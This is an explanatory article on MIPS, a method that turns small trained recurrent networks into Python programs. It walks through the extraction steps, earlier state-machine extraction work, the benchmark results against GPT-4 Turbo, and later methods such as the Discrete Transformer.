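# MIPS: turning trained neural networks into Python programs, and the case for provably safe AI

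## What MIPS set out to do

MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis) turns a trained neural network into an ordinary computer program. It trains a small network on examples of a task, analyzes the network's weights and internal activity, and writes what the network learned as a short Python program, without a person inspecting the network. In *Opening the AI Black Box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested MIPS on 62 small tasks, such as adding binary numbers, and it produced a correct program for 32. The physicist Max Tegmark, one of the researchers, wanted the work to serve a larger proposal he made with Steve Omohundro, that powerful AI should run as code with a proof of safety attached.

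MIPS is motivated by a weakness of testing. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, and during training an optimizer adjusts its constants, called weights, until the outputs match the examples. Nobody writes down the procedure the network follows, and in general nobody can work it out from the trained weights. The usual evidence that a network works is therefore its score on examples held back from training, and even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that it will work on any other input.

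In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) trained a network to recognize simple email addresses. It classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. But within seconds, their analysis found that the network also accepts 25.net, 2hs.net and 5x.nem, which are invalid because they have no @ sign. Random sampling found no such mistakes in 400 seconds. Weiss and colleagues called cases like this "annoyingly frequent".

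### A network as a machine with states

The networks in MIPS are recurrent neural networks (RNNs). An RNN reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. With xᵢ for the input at step i, hᵢ for the hidden state and yᵢ for the output, two equations describe it:

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)

yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

The update function f computes the new hidden state from the old one and the current input. The readout function g computes the output from the hidden state. In MIPS, both are small neural networks, and the hidden state starts at zero.

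For example, a network can add binary numbers as people do on paper, from the rightmost column to the left. To add 3 (011) and 1 (001), it first receives the pair 1 and 1. The digit to write is 0, with 1 to carry. The next pair is 1 and 0, which makes two again with the carry, so the digit is again 0 and the carry 1. The last pair is 0 and 0, and adding the carry gives 1. The answer is 100, or 4. Since the readout has access only to the hidden state, the hidden state after each column has to record both the digit to write and the carry. Each is 0 or 1, so there are four combinations to tell apart, however long the numbers are.

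A device that works this way is a finite state machine, which has a finite set of states and a fixed table giving the next state and the output for each input. The relevant type here is the Moore machine, whose output depends only on the current state. *Reservoir Memory Machines as Neural Computers* (2020) defines it with six parts: the set of states, the possible inputs, the possible outputs, a transition function, a starting state and an output function. In the two equations above, f is the transition function and g is the output function. The match is imperfect because a hidden state is a vector of real numbers, so there are infinitely many possible hidden states.

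Discrete data removes the difficulty, at least for sequences of limited length. An adder for ten-bit numbers receives one of four pairs of bits at each step, so it can reach at most 4 + 4² + … + 4¹⁰ hidden states after the start, or about 1.4 million. In principle, lookup tables could therefore replace f and g. With no limit on length the argument fails, which is why Weiss and colleagues describe an RNN as a state machine that is "possibly infinite". A table covering all 1.4 million states would be impractically large, but a much smaller one is enough. When Michaud and colleagues plotted about 10,000 hidden states of their addition network, the points fell into four tight clusters, one for each combination of digit and carry. Treating each cluster as a single state gives a table with sixteen rows, one for each combination of state and input pair.

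Clustering can go wrong because two hidden states count as the same machine state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible continuation of the input, and being close together does not guarantee that. Kolen's *Fool's Gold* gives a counterexample, a recurrent network with three state units. Kolen started it from a thousand points inside a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventeenth step some of the points gave one output and some the other, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region that the network can reach. However finely one divides such a space, the points in an extracted "state" eventually separate, so the extracted finite state machine does not truly describe the network.

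Kolen also pointed out that the network's true dynamics don't matter if an engineer uses the network only to obtain a state machine and then discards it. All that matters then is whether the state machine is right for the task. MIPS is meant for this kind of use, with the Python program as the product. However, a proof about the program applies to the network only if the two behave alike.

### Synthesis, interpretability, proof

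MIPS combines three mostly separate fields. One is program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs. In programming by example, the version relevant here, the computer receives only pairs of inputs and outputs and has to find a program that fits them. Many methods search a space of possible programs, which grows very fast with program length.

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained network computes its outputs. Researchers look for structure in the network's weights and internal activity and try to reconstruct its algorithm. They had worked out how some small networks do modular arithmetic, for instance, but they did this by hand, case by case, and Michaud and colleagues say such efforts produced pseudocode at best.

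Formal verification is machine-checked proof that a program meets a specification, a precise statement of what it must do. For an adder, the specification is that the output, read as a number, equals the sum of the two inputs. There are 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of 64-bit inputs, far too many to test, but a proof covers them all. People generally regard such proofs as out of reach for powerful AI, and *Opening the AI Black Box* gives two reasons: neural networks seem too messy to verify, and using interpretability to convert them into verifiable code seems to take too much labor. MIPS avoids the first problem by verifying a program instead of the network, and addresses the second by automating the conversion.

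A language model can also write a program from examples, and Michaud and colleagues compared MIPS with GPT-4 Turbo. But a language model has learned from a huge amount of human code, much of it on sites such as GitHub, while MIPS uses none. Gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts every weight in a network in the direction that reduces the error, has to find a working algorithm from the task's inputs and outputs alone. MIPS then translates the algorithm in the trained network's weights into Python.

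For this reason Michaud and colleagues call their approach "search-free", which is a slight overstatement. MIPS searches for the smallest network that can do the task, and later finds some of the formulas by brute force. But each of those formulas describes only part of a single step, and MIPS never has to search over whole programs with loops. The method also relies on human knowledge, since people chose the operations that may appear in a formula (including absolute value and remainder) and wrote the template for the loop. They suggest that a method that uses no human examples could discover entirely new algorithms, but the program they single out for addition is a rediscovery of the ripple-carry adder, which passes a carry from column to column, as in the sum above.

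### Earlier work: tables from networks

The idea of extracting state machines from RNNs was more than thirty years old when MIPS appeared. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, trace the question to a 1967 chapter by Marvin Minsky and describe the procedure that most later methods follow. These methods record the network's hidden states while it processes many strings, cluster those states, and note which cluster follows which on each input symbol. They then merge the redundant states, for which there is a standard algorithm.

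Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, used a very simple form of clustering. They cut the range of each hidden unit into q equal parts, so that N units give qᴺ cells, and treated each cell the network visited as a state. To test the method, they had a computer generate a random ten-state grammar, a rule that sorts strings of 0s and 1s into allowed and forbidden. They trained networks on 1,000 strings without knowing the grammar themselves, then checked them on all 65,535 strings of up to fifteen symbols. Every network made some errors, usually on less than 1 percent of the strings. The machine they extracted made none and matched the hidden grammar exactly. Watrous and Kuhn (1991), in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, demonstrated their own extraction at about the same time.

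A state machine copied from a network can outperform it because the network's small numerical errors can accumulate over a long string, while the state machine is always in exactly one of its states and has no such errors to accumulate. MIPS depends on the same effect. If the network has learned a slightly imprecise version of the right algorithm, rounding away the imprecision gives a program more exact than the network.

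Wang and colleagues tested the recipe on seven standard grammars, training ten networks for each from random starting states and varying the number of clusters from 3 to 15. On average, they recovered a fully accurate machine in 75 percent of runs, though in only half for the worst grammar. Many of the failures came from allowing too few clusters. They offered this as an answer to Kolen, and it is a fair one for these grammars. But the correct machines have only three to six states, so the result does not show that larger networks, or networks trained on messier tasks, form such tidy clusters.

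The extracted machines could also be too large. When Weiss and colleagues partitioned the hidden spaces of networks with 50 or more units, as the early work did, they often got machines with more than 60,000 states that were still incomplete after 1,000 seconds. Their own method instead proposes a small machine, looks for a string on which the machine and the network disagree, and revises the machine. For networks that had learned ten-state languages, this usually produced a small, accurate machine within 30 seconds. It failed on the email network, where the last proposal had 134 states and did hardly better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspected that what the network had learned was too complicated for any small machine to represent. MIPS has the same limit, since no extraction method can find a simple algorithm in a network that did not learn one.

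There is also some evidence that the states found this way are present in the network, though they don't always match one for one. In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) looked for a simple function to decode an RNN's hidden state into a state of the smallest correct machine. They found a function that decodes the hidden state into a small group of those states, and the groups often had a simple interpretation.

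The extraction methods all produce a table, or a diagram equivalent to one. MIPS also looks for formulas. For addition, the sixteen rows shrink to two rules about three bits, the two inputs and the old carry: the digit to write is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two are. The gain is much larger with integers. One of the benchmark tasks is to output the sum of the last two numbers in a list. The state has to hold two numbers, so if they run from 0 to 99, there are 10,000 states and, with 100 possible inputs for each, a million rows in the table. Training may never visit many of those rows, but the formula xᵢ + xᵢ₋₁ fills them all in and also holds beyond 99. To find such a formula, MIPS has to work out which numbers a hidden state represents, and clustering alone does not reveal that.

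### The opposite direction

Programs can also be turned into networks. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that converts readable programs into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond roughly to the parts of a transformer. One example computes, at each position in a string, the fraction of letters so far that are x. In the compiled network, one layer marks every x with a 1, and an attention layer, which moves information between positions, averages the marks so far.

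Compiling a known program into a transformer lets researchers check whether an interpretability method explains the network correctly. This is hard to tell with a trained transformer, because nobody knows what program it runs. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, used the Tracr compiler to generate about 533,000 pairs of programs and weights, then trained a second transformer on them to recover the program from the weights. On 1,000 new cases, 73 percent of its outputs were functionally equivalent to the original program.

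That score is higher than 32 out of 62, but the two are not comparable because compiled weights are sparse and orderly. Thurnherr and Riesen stress how different they are from the dense, unstructured weights that training produces. Their decompiler was also about a thousand times larger than the networks it could decompile. Friedman, Wettig and Chen took an intermediate approach in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), constraining a transformer during training so that it converts directly into an equivalent Python program. MIPS keeps the network as small as possible but otherwise leaves the weights unconstrained during training, then tries to clean them up afterwards.

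### The paper and its claim

The work first came out as a preprint in February 2024. Vedang Lad, one of the ten authors, presented it again that May in an MIT master's thesis, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Progress Towards Quantitative AI Safety*, which Tegmark supervised. A revised version went to the journal *Entropy* in September and was published on December 2, 2024. The main results are the same in the preprint and the journal version.

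The framing changed between the preprint and the version in *Entropy*. The preprint's abstract opened by presenting a novel method for program synthesis. The published abstract opens with the question of whether AI black boxes can be turned into code at all, and the answer that this is "not entirely impossible". Michaud and colleagues add that they do not aim to outcompete other program synthesis methods, and that MIPS does not fully solve the problem of automatic interpretability. It is a proof of concept for simple algorithms and small networks. One genuine example, such as the binary adder, is enough to show that the conversion is not impossible. The case about powerful AI depends on how often the method works and how far it would extend, which one example cannot establish.

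## How MIPS extracts a program, step by step

MIPS trains a network, rewrites its weights in a simpler form, works out what the hidden states represent, and then finds formulas for the update and the readout. The formula search is crude and tolerates no errors, so most of the work goes into making the update and readout easy to describe.

### Training the smallest network

MIPS looks for the smallest network that can learn the task. Five whole numbers set its size: the length n of the hidden state, the width and depth of the update network f, and the width and depth of the readout network g. Width is the number of neurons in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. In *Opening the AI Black Box*, n goes up to 128, the widths up to 256 and the depths up to 3, which gives 128 × 256 × 3 × 256 × 3 = 75,497,472 combinations.

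Small size helps because spare neurons give a network more ways to do the same calculation. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) reports that oversized networks can compute exactly the same function with nearly uncorrelated internal representations. Small networks can still vary in this way, though less. In the same paper, gradient descent produced six distinct two-neuron networks for exclusive or (output 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1), which fell into two families that solve the task with different functions.

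MIPS decides which of two networks is smaller by comparing the five numbers in order of importance: the depth of g, the depth of f, the length of the hidden state, the width of g and the width of f. Putting depth first helps later because a one-layer network is linear, meaning that its output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Of the 62 networks that MIPS selected, 61 have a linear readout and 24 have a linear update. But the ranking can favor odd designs. For the parity of the last two bits (whether their sum is odd), MIPS selected a hidden state of one number and an update network 229 neurons wide. For the parity of the last three bits, it selected a hidden state of two numbers and an update network five neurons wide.

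Training millions of networks would take too long, so MIPS tries only some of the sizes on the ranked list. It starts at position 65,536, where n first reaches 2, and trains five networks from different random starting weights (the "seeds"). If none gets a whole test batch right, MIPS multiplies the position by 2^(1/4), an increase of about 19 percent, and tries again. It would reach the end of the list after about forty sizes. Once a size works, MIPS uses binary search to find the lowest position that still works.

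Binary search assumes that every position after a working one also works, but that isn't guaranteed here. The widths drop back to 1 each time n goes up, and five unlucky starts can rule out a size that would work. For the task of computing the absolute difference between the current and previous numbers, MIPS chose a network with a two-layer readout, the only one in the benchmark, although a network with a linear readout and a two-layer update four neurons wide can do the same task and ranks lower.

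Each network trains for 10,000 or 20,000 steps on batches of 4,096 examples. The error measure is ½ log(1 + (x − y)²), where x is the network's output and y is the desired output. It penalizes large errors much less than the usual squared error does, and Michaud and colleagues found that it made training more stable.

A test batch has 65,536 examples, and a network needs only one perfect batch to pass. Ten-bit addition has about a million possible input pairs, so a batch covers at most about 6 percent of them. A network that is wrong on one input in 100,000 would pass about half the time. A network can also get a perfect score without exact outputs. The networks for bitwise AND and OR have a test loss of 0.0303, which is what an error of ¼ on every output would give, and outputs with that error still round to the right bit.

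### Putting the weights in a standard form

Even the smallest network usually has weights that look random, because many sets of weights compute the same function. For example, one network could keep a running total by adding each input x to its hidden state. Another could add 7x each time and divide by 7 in the readout, which would make its hidden states seven times as large but leave its outputs the same.

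When the hidden state has several numbers, an invertible matrix A (one whose effect another matrix, A⁻¹, can undo) takes the place of the 7. Suppose the update is linear,

hᵢ = Whᵢ₋₁ + Vxᵢ + b

and the readout begins by computing Uhᵢ + c. Now replace every hidden state h with Ah. The outputs stay the same if the weights change to match:

W → AWA⁻¹, V → AV, b → Ab, U → UA⁻¹

Each A⁻¹ cancels the A in the hidden state that it multiplies. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys many such symmetries, such as reordering the neurons in a layer, or doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron (which outputs zero for any negative input) and halving the weights out of it. For a hidden state of five numbers, A has 25 entries, and training from random weights produces an arbitrary version of the network. MIPS can pick a better version by applying five normalizers,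 always in the same order.

The first is whitening. MIPS runs the training data through the network, collects the hidden states, and rescales the space so that the states spread equally in every direction. This only makes the next calculation more numerically stable, and that calculation does not preserve the equal spread.

Most of the simplification comes from the Jordan normal form. Ideally, A would make W diagonal, so that each number in the hidden state depends only on its own previous value and the input. Some matrices can't be made diagonal, including the one for a memory that moves each number to the next slot. The Jordan form handles these by also allowing 1s just above the diagonal, each of which feeds one number into its neighbor.

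The Jordan form is unstable. Take a W with rows (0, 1) and (δ, 0). If δ is exactly zero, W is already in Jordan form and copies the second number into the first slot. If δ is 0.0001, the exact Jordan form is diagonal, with entries 0.01 and −0.01, and no copying is visible. Trained weights are almost never exactly zero, so Michaud and colleagues treat any δ smaller than 0.7 as zero. They also group eigenvalues, the numbers that end up on the diagonal, if they lie within 0.7 of each other. This very loose tolerance suits tasks where the true values are 0 and 1, but it would lump 1 together with ½. A bad grouping doesn't change the network's outputs, since any invertible A preserves them, but it can leave the weights untidy. The same goes for nonlinear updates, where MIPS calculates W as though the nonlinear parts were absent.

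The Jordan form still leaves some freedom, because certain matrices A leave W unchanged but change V, the weights on the input. These are Toeplitz matrices, which have the same number all along each diagonal. When it can do so stably, MIPS uses them to make the input enter each block of the hidden state in just one place.

De-biasing removes any part of the constant b that W maps to zero at the next step. That part can affect only the current output, so MIPS adjusts the readout's constant c to compensate.

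The last normalizer, quantization, rounds every weight within 0.01 of an integer to that integer. Unlike changing A, this alters the function. It usually helps, since a weight of 0.997 is probably a 1 that training didn't quite reach. But if the correct weight really is 0.995, because a stored value should decay by half a percent per step, rounding stops the decay and leaves the value about 5 percent too high after ten steps.

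The task of adding the last five numbers in a list shows how much the normalizers help. MIPS wrote one program without them and one with them. Both programs have five variables, and both update all five at once when a new number x arrives:

| | Without normalizers | With normalizers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values of a to e | 198, −11, −3, 483, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| New a | −b + c + 190 | x |
| New b | b − c − d − e + x + 480 | a |
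| New c | b − e + 8 | b |
| New d | −b + e − x + 472 | c |
| New e | a + b − e − 187 | d |
| Output | 483 − d | a + b + c + d + e |

The program on the right is a shift register. Each number enters at a, moves down one place per step and drops out after e, and the output is the sum of all five places. The program on the left is also correct, though this is hard to see from reading it. You can check it by entering a single 1 followed by zeros. The variable d falls from 483 to 482 for exactly five steps, and then all five variables return to their starting values. The output is therefore 1 five times and 0 from then on. Because every rule is linear, this shows that the program adds up the last five numbers of any list.

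According to the preprint of *Opening the AI Black Box*, the Jordan form simplified the recurrent part of this program, and the Toeplitz and de-biasing steps made x appear in fewer places. MIPS succeeded on some other tasks only because of the normalizers.

### Reading the hidden states

The hidden states are still vectors of real numbers, and MIPS has to turn them into discrete values. It looks for clusters, which represent bits, and grids, which represent integers.

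Nothing in the training data requires a network to develop a small set of states, so it is not obvious why one would. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, studied this in a network with 100 hidden units, trained on all sequences of up to ten bits to track whether the number of 1s so far is odd. The network began with few distinct states and random outputs, then developed a separate hidden state for each sequence as it learned the training data. Once the training error reached zero, the states merged until only a finite number remained, and the network then worked on sequences as long as 10,000 bits.

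Their explanation is that nearby hidden states produce similar outputs. If two sequences need the same output and the network is right on only one, moving the other's hidden state closer to the correct one's reduces the error. All 103,460 pairs of states that merged agreed on all future outputs. But their theory predicts that states for short sequences may stay separate even when the task doesn't require it, so a machine extracted from such a network can be correct and still have more states than it needs.

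If the states represent b bits, they should form 2ᵇ clusters. Sometimes the clusters are the corners of a parallelogram or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and sometimes they are scattered irregularly, so their positions don't reliably show which cluster is 00 and which is 01. MIPS tries every possible labeling and keeps the one that leads to the shortest program. For addition, the best labeling uses the first bit for the digit to write and the second for the carry. If we swapped the labels of the two clusters with digit 0, the program would have to compute the carry from both bits instead of reading it from the second.

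With b bits, the number of labelings is (2ᵇ)!, which is 24 for two bits, 40,320 for three, and about 2 × 10¹³ for four. Trying all the four-bit labelings at a million per second would take eight months. None of the published programs that MIPS found with its Boolean method has more than three bits of state.

For integers, trying every labeling is out of the question, but the geometry is more helpful. Michaud and colleagues found that networks tend to store n integers along n directions, usually not at right angles and with a constant offset. The hidden states then lie on a skewed grid, or lattice:

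h = Ak + b

Here k is a list of integers, the columns of A are the grid's basis vectors, and b is its origin. (This A and b are different from those in the previous stage.) The integer autoencoder must find A, b and the integers from the points alone. An autoencoder compresses data into a shorter code from which it can approximately recover the original, and here the code is the list k.

With one dimension, the method is to find the greatest common divisor of the gaps between points. Take hidden states at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps are 1.5, 3.0, 4.5 and 6.0, all multiples of 1.5, so

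{1.7, 3.2, 6.2, 7.7} = 1.5 × {1, 2, 4, 5} + 0.2

The grid also has a point at 4.7, for the integer 3, which never appeared in the data. Missing points are normal, but too many can make the method find the wrong spacing. If the only hidden states were 1.7, 4.7 and 7.7, it would find a spacing of 3 and miss every second integer.

The points don't determine where counting starts or which direction it goes. The offset could also be 1.7, with integers 0, 1, 3 and 4. This is why the programs contain many strange constants. For example, when the task is to repeat the current number x, the MIPS program stores 99 − x and then outputs 99 minus the stored value.

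In two dimensions, gaps are vectors, which can't be divided by one another, so MIPS compares areas. Any two gap vectors span a parallelogram whose area is a whole multiple of the area of one grid cell. If the data contain enough different gaps, the greatest common divisor of these areas is the area of one cell. MIPS finds the cell's sides using Euclid's algorithm, which computes a greatest common divisor by repeated division with remainder.

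For example, suppose the gaps include (1, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 5). With (1, 0) as the shared side, (1, 5) gives an area of 5 and (0, 3) an area of 3. Euclid's algorithm computes 5 − 3 = 2 and then 3 − 2 = 1. The same subtractions on the vectors give (1, 5) − (0, 3) = (1, 2) and then (0, 3) − (1, 2) = (−1, 1). So (1, 0) and (−1, 1) span a cell of area 1, and their whole-number combinations reach every point of the grid. Many other pairs generate the same grid, including (3, 5) and (4, 7), so MIPS adds or subtracts whole multiples of one vector from another until none gets any shorter. Adding (1, 0) to (−1, 1), for instance, gives (0, 1). In higher dimensions, the method is the same but uses volumes instead of areas.

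Real hidden states are noisy, so the remainders never reach exactly zero, and MIPS stops when one falls below a threshold. It also uses only the hidden states in a small region, so that the algorithm finishes in a few steps, before errors build up. The right threshold and region for a given network aren't known in advance, so MIPS tries a range of both and keeps the grid with the shortest description. The description length grows with the size of the integers and with the distance between the points and the grid. This penalizes very fine grids, which pass close to any set of points but need huge integers, as well as coarse grids, which have small integers but large errors. The true grid should keep both the integers and the errors small. Even so, noise can leave a few wrong integers in the table, which is enough to make the next stage fail.

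If the update is linear or nearly linear, MIPS can take a shortcut and calculate the sides of the grid from the weights. The hidden state is then a sum of the inputs so far, each multiplied by a fixed vector: V for the current input, WV for the one before, W²V for the one before that, and so on. Because the inputs are integers, these vectors are the sides of the grid. MIPS keeps the longest ones. For a network that adds the last two numbers, those are V and WV, and the rest are close to zero.

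### Finding the formulas

Once every hidden state has a label, f and g become tables of bits or integers. MIPS looks for a formula for each variable separately.

With bits, a correct formula always exists, because one can list every row of the table where the result is 1 and join the rows with "or" (disjunctive normal form). If the result depends only on how many inputs are 1, MIPS also writes a formula using their sum. It then keeps the shortest formula. In binary addition, for example, the new carry is 1 for four of the eight combinations of the two input bits and the old carry, so the disjunctive normal form has four clauses. The shorter formula is that the three bits sum to more than 1.

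The resulting program can still be clumsy. For bitwise AND, MIPS found a correct program with two bits of state, but the formula for one of them has six clauses. The program has two states for "exactly one input is 1" and enters one or the other depending on the previous pair of inputs. AND doesn't depend on earlier inputs, so one of these states is redundant in the way van Rossem and Saxe describe, and it makes the formula much longer.

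For integers, MIPS first checks whether the table is linear. If it is, MIPS finds the coefficients by ordinary linear regression and rounds them to whole numbers. Otherwise it uses a brute-force solver from AI Feynman, an earlier formula-finding program that Tegmark helped to write. The solver tries expressions of up to six symbols, each of which is a variable, a constant or an operation. The operations include adding or subtracting 1, absolute value, a test for zero, addition, subtraction, multiplication and remainder. For example, |b − a| takes four symbols, and the remainder of a + b after division by 3 takes five. The usual formula for the larger of two numbers, (a + b + |a − b|)/2, is too long and needs division, which the solver doesn't have.

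The solver accepts the first expression that matches all 100 data points, so a single wrong integer among them rules out the right formula. If no expression fits, MIPS inserts the variable `a` as a placeholder, and the program runs but gives wrong answers.

The formulas then go into a Python template with a loop over the input list. For binary addition, MIPS produced these two update rules, where ^ is exclusive or:

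```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b+c+d>1
```

The variables c and d are the current bits of the two numbers, and a and b are the two bits of state, which both start at 0. After each step the program outputs a. To add 3 and 1, the program takes the lowest bit first, so 3 is 110 and 1 is 100:

| Step | c | d | Old b | New a (output) | New b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
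| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 001, which is 100 in the usual order, or 4 in decimal. The loop always runs ten times, and the other seven steps output zeros.

The carry is b. Neither rule uses the old value of a, so only the carry passes from one column to the next. MIPS doesn't label b as the carry, so the reader has to recognize it, which is easy with only two short rules.

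## What MIPS solved, where it failed and what later methods add

Michaud and colleagues wrote the 62 benchmark tasks by hand. Each task turns one or two lists of 10 or 20 whole numbers into a new list, for example by adding two binary numbers or marking with a 1 every item that equals the one before it. They threw out any task on which training failed to reach 100 percent accuracy, so the benchmark measures how often MIPS can turn a working network into a program, not how often training produces one. A task counts as solved only if the Python program gets every answer right.

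MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks, or 52 percent. Many of the tasks are variants of one another, so a different choice of variants could have made this percentage much higher or lower, and it should not be read as a general success rate. Thirteen of the 32 solved tasks involve either repeating an item from the list or adding up the last few items. Five of the 30 unsolved tasks involve computing the same running total, modulo 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8.

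Some of the successes are less obvious. In one of the physics tasks, each input x pushes an object that gravity pulls down. The velocity changes by x − 1, and then the position changes by the velocity. MIPS found this program, in which a starts at 72 and b at 513:

```
next_a = a-x+1
next_b = -a+b+x+71
y = b-513
```

If v stands for 72 − a and p for b − 513, the program's first line adds x − 1 to v, the second adds the new v to p, and the output is p. The program is exactly right, but a reader has to work out which variable represents the velocity.

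### The comparison with GPT-4

Michaud and colleagues gave the same tasks to GPT-4 Turbo, which solved 30. The two methods often succeeded on different tasks:

| | GPT-4 Turbo solved | GPT-4 Turbo failed |
|---|---|---|
| MIPS solved | 19 | 13 |
| MIPS failed | 11 | 19 |

Only MIPS solved binary addition and three of the four physics tasks. Only GPT-4 Turbo solved the minimum and maximum so far.

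MIPS and GPT-4 Turbo were not tested on equal terms. GPT-4 Turbo was given one pair of ten-item lists and had three tries to propose a formula and turn it into Python. Each RNN trained on 41 to 82 million examples, but without the human code that GPT-4 Turbo had learned from. Michaud and colleagues say the benchmark can never show that MIPS is better than a language model, only that it can solve some tasks that a language model fails.

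Even the individual results for GPT-4 Turbo are hard to interpret. It solved the sums of the last four, five, six and seven numbers but failed on the sums of the last two and three. It solved addition in base 6 but not in bases 2, 3, 4, 5 or 7. This pattern looks more like luck than ability. The prompt also told the model to test its program on the same pair of lists it had just seen. The paper describes no other test, so a wrong formula that happened to fit ten numbers may have counted as a success.

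GPT-4 Turbo was OpenAI's newest model in January 2024, so its score does not indicate how many of these tasks a current language model would solve.

### Linear networks and the rest

The paper lists the results in one table and the size of each network in another. Joining the two shows what mattered most. If the smallest network that could do the task was linear throughout, MIPS nearly always succeeded. Otherwise it usually failed:

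| Smallest network | Tasks | Solved by MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Linear throughout | 23 | 21 |
| Nonlinear, inputs are bits | 15 | 7 |
| Nonlinear, inputs are integers | 24 | 4 |

(The columns for the update and the readout seem to be swapped in the table of sizes. It gives the extra layer for the absolute value of the current number to the readout, while the program takes the absolute value in the update. The counts above don't depend on this.)

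A linear network is just a few weighted sums, so once MIPS has simplified the weights there is little left to work out. MIPS failed on two linear tasks, both unusual. The first is to output 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on regardless of the input. MIPS's shortcut for linear networks builds its grid from the effects of the inputs, and it probably failed because the inputs have no effect in this task. The second is a physics task with a magnetic field, whose rule multiplies the existing velocity by √2 at every step, so the numbers and any errors in them grow 32-fold over ten steps.

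The size of the hidden state also mattered. The 11 nonlinear tasks that MIPS solved all had a hidden state of one or two numbers, and it solved none of the 14 that needed three or more.

MIPS can fail on tasks that networks learn easily. Michaud and colleagues included eight tasks with majorities, minimums, maximums and absolute values because they expected networks of ReLU neurons to learn them easily. The networks learned all eight, but MIPS could extract a program for only two.

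### Why extraction failed

*Opening the AI Black Box* names two main causes. The first is noise and nonlinearity, as in the task of subtracting the previous number's absolute value from the current one's. The formula is short, and the hidden states lie close to a grid, but MIPS assigns the wrong integer to a few of them, so its search for an exact fit fails. A person could still guess the formula from the resulting table. Michaud and colleagues suggest extracting the formula from a smaller range of numbers, where there should be fewer errors.

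The second cause is that some networks compute with continuous values. This happens in the majority tasks, the simplest of which is to say whether 0 or 1 has been more common so far. The network for this task has a linear readout and a hidden state of one number. That number must both give the answer and record how far ahead the leader is, which the network needs to process the next item. The outputs therefore can't all be exactly 0 or 1. They have to vary slightly with the size of the lead, and rounding removes this variation. The test loss fits this explanation, since an error of about 0.09 on every output would produce it. A method that looks for a few bits or a grid of integers will miss information stored this way.

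These two causes don't obviously explain why MIPS failed on some very small networks with a test loss of zero. The network for base-3 addition has a hidden state of two numbers and an update five neurons wide, one neuron wider than the binary adder's. But the usual formula for the digit is the remainder when the sum of three variables is divided by 3. That formula takes seven symbols, one more than MIPS's formula search allows, so MIPS would have missed it even with a perfect table.

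The network for the minimum so far is even smaller, with one number of hidden state and two neurons. MIPS fails here because its search leaves out ReLU, the operation the network itself is built from. As with the maximum, the search can't reach the formula based on absolute values. If ReLU were allowed, the minimum of a and b could be written as a − ReLU(a − b), which takes exactly six symbols.

Both of those limits look easy to fix, but others don't. MIPS solved the parity of the last two bits and of the last three, but not of the last four, where the state holds four bits and there are too many labelings to try. It also found the short formula for the running total modulo 3 but missed the same formula for modulo 4, where the network spread the state over two numbers instead of one. For modulo 8, the smallest network that training found used 67 numbers. Michaud and colleagues write that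 many of their failures "failed only just barely", which is believable for the noisy tables but much less so for this last case.

### Beyond recurrent networks and whole numbers

MIPS works only on RNNs and handles only bits and integers. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) addresses both restrictions with the Discrete Transformer, a transformer built so that a program can be extracted from it. It keeps each result as a separate number, whereas the layers of an ordinary transformer add their results into a shared vector, where they overlap. An attention head can copy only one number from one position, and each of the small networks that do the arithmetic normally takes just two numbers and returns one. Training starts with weighted mixtures of the possible choices and gradually narrows each mixture to a single choice.

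Extraction is then fairly direct. Zhang and colleagues check whether each head always looks the same distance back, or always picks the largest or smallest recent value. They fit a formula to each small network and trace the calculation backwards from the output. For the parity of the last two bits, the raw program is full of coefficients such as 3.57 and −0.56, but after simplification and rounding it becomes

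yᵢ = xᵢ + xᵢ₋₁ − 2xᵢxᵢ₋₁

which is 1 exactly when the two bits differ.

The programs extracted from the Discrete Transformer were fully accurate on 20 of 24 discrete tasks, most of them from the MIPS benchmark. Zhang and colleagues credit MIPS with 21, though two of those, the maximum and minimum of the last two numbers, aren't on the list in *Opening the AI Black Box*. The scores are close partly because the comparison includes only three of the 30 tasks MIPS had failed on. The Discrete Transformer also failed on those three, scoring 0.98 on balanced parentheses, 0.67 on binary division by 3 and 0.02 on the magnetic field. It scored 0.99 on binary addition, which MIPS solves exactly.

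On tasks with a running state, the Discrete Transformer can use its earlier outputs as well as the inputs. For a running total, the previous output is all the state it needs, but in binary addition the carry never appears in the output, which may explain the errors. Zhang and colleagues also note that passing a state along a sequence may take more layers as the sequence gets longer, a problem that an RNN avoids by looping.

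The Discrete Transformer does add support for continuous values. Zhang and colleagues tried five tasks that MIPS can't represent, including a moving average and a damped oscillator, and the extracted programs had typical errors between 0.0000004 and 0.009. They could also influence which algorithm the network learned. For the maximum of two numbers, it normally used a ReLU formula, but when they removed the arithmetic networks, it learned an attention head that copies the larger number. So several programs can fit the same data, and the architecture affects which one is extracted.

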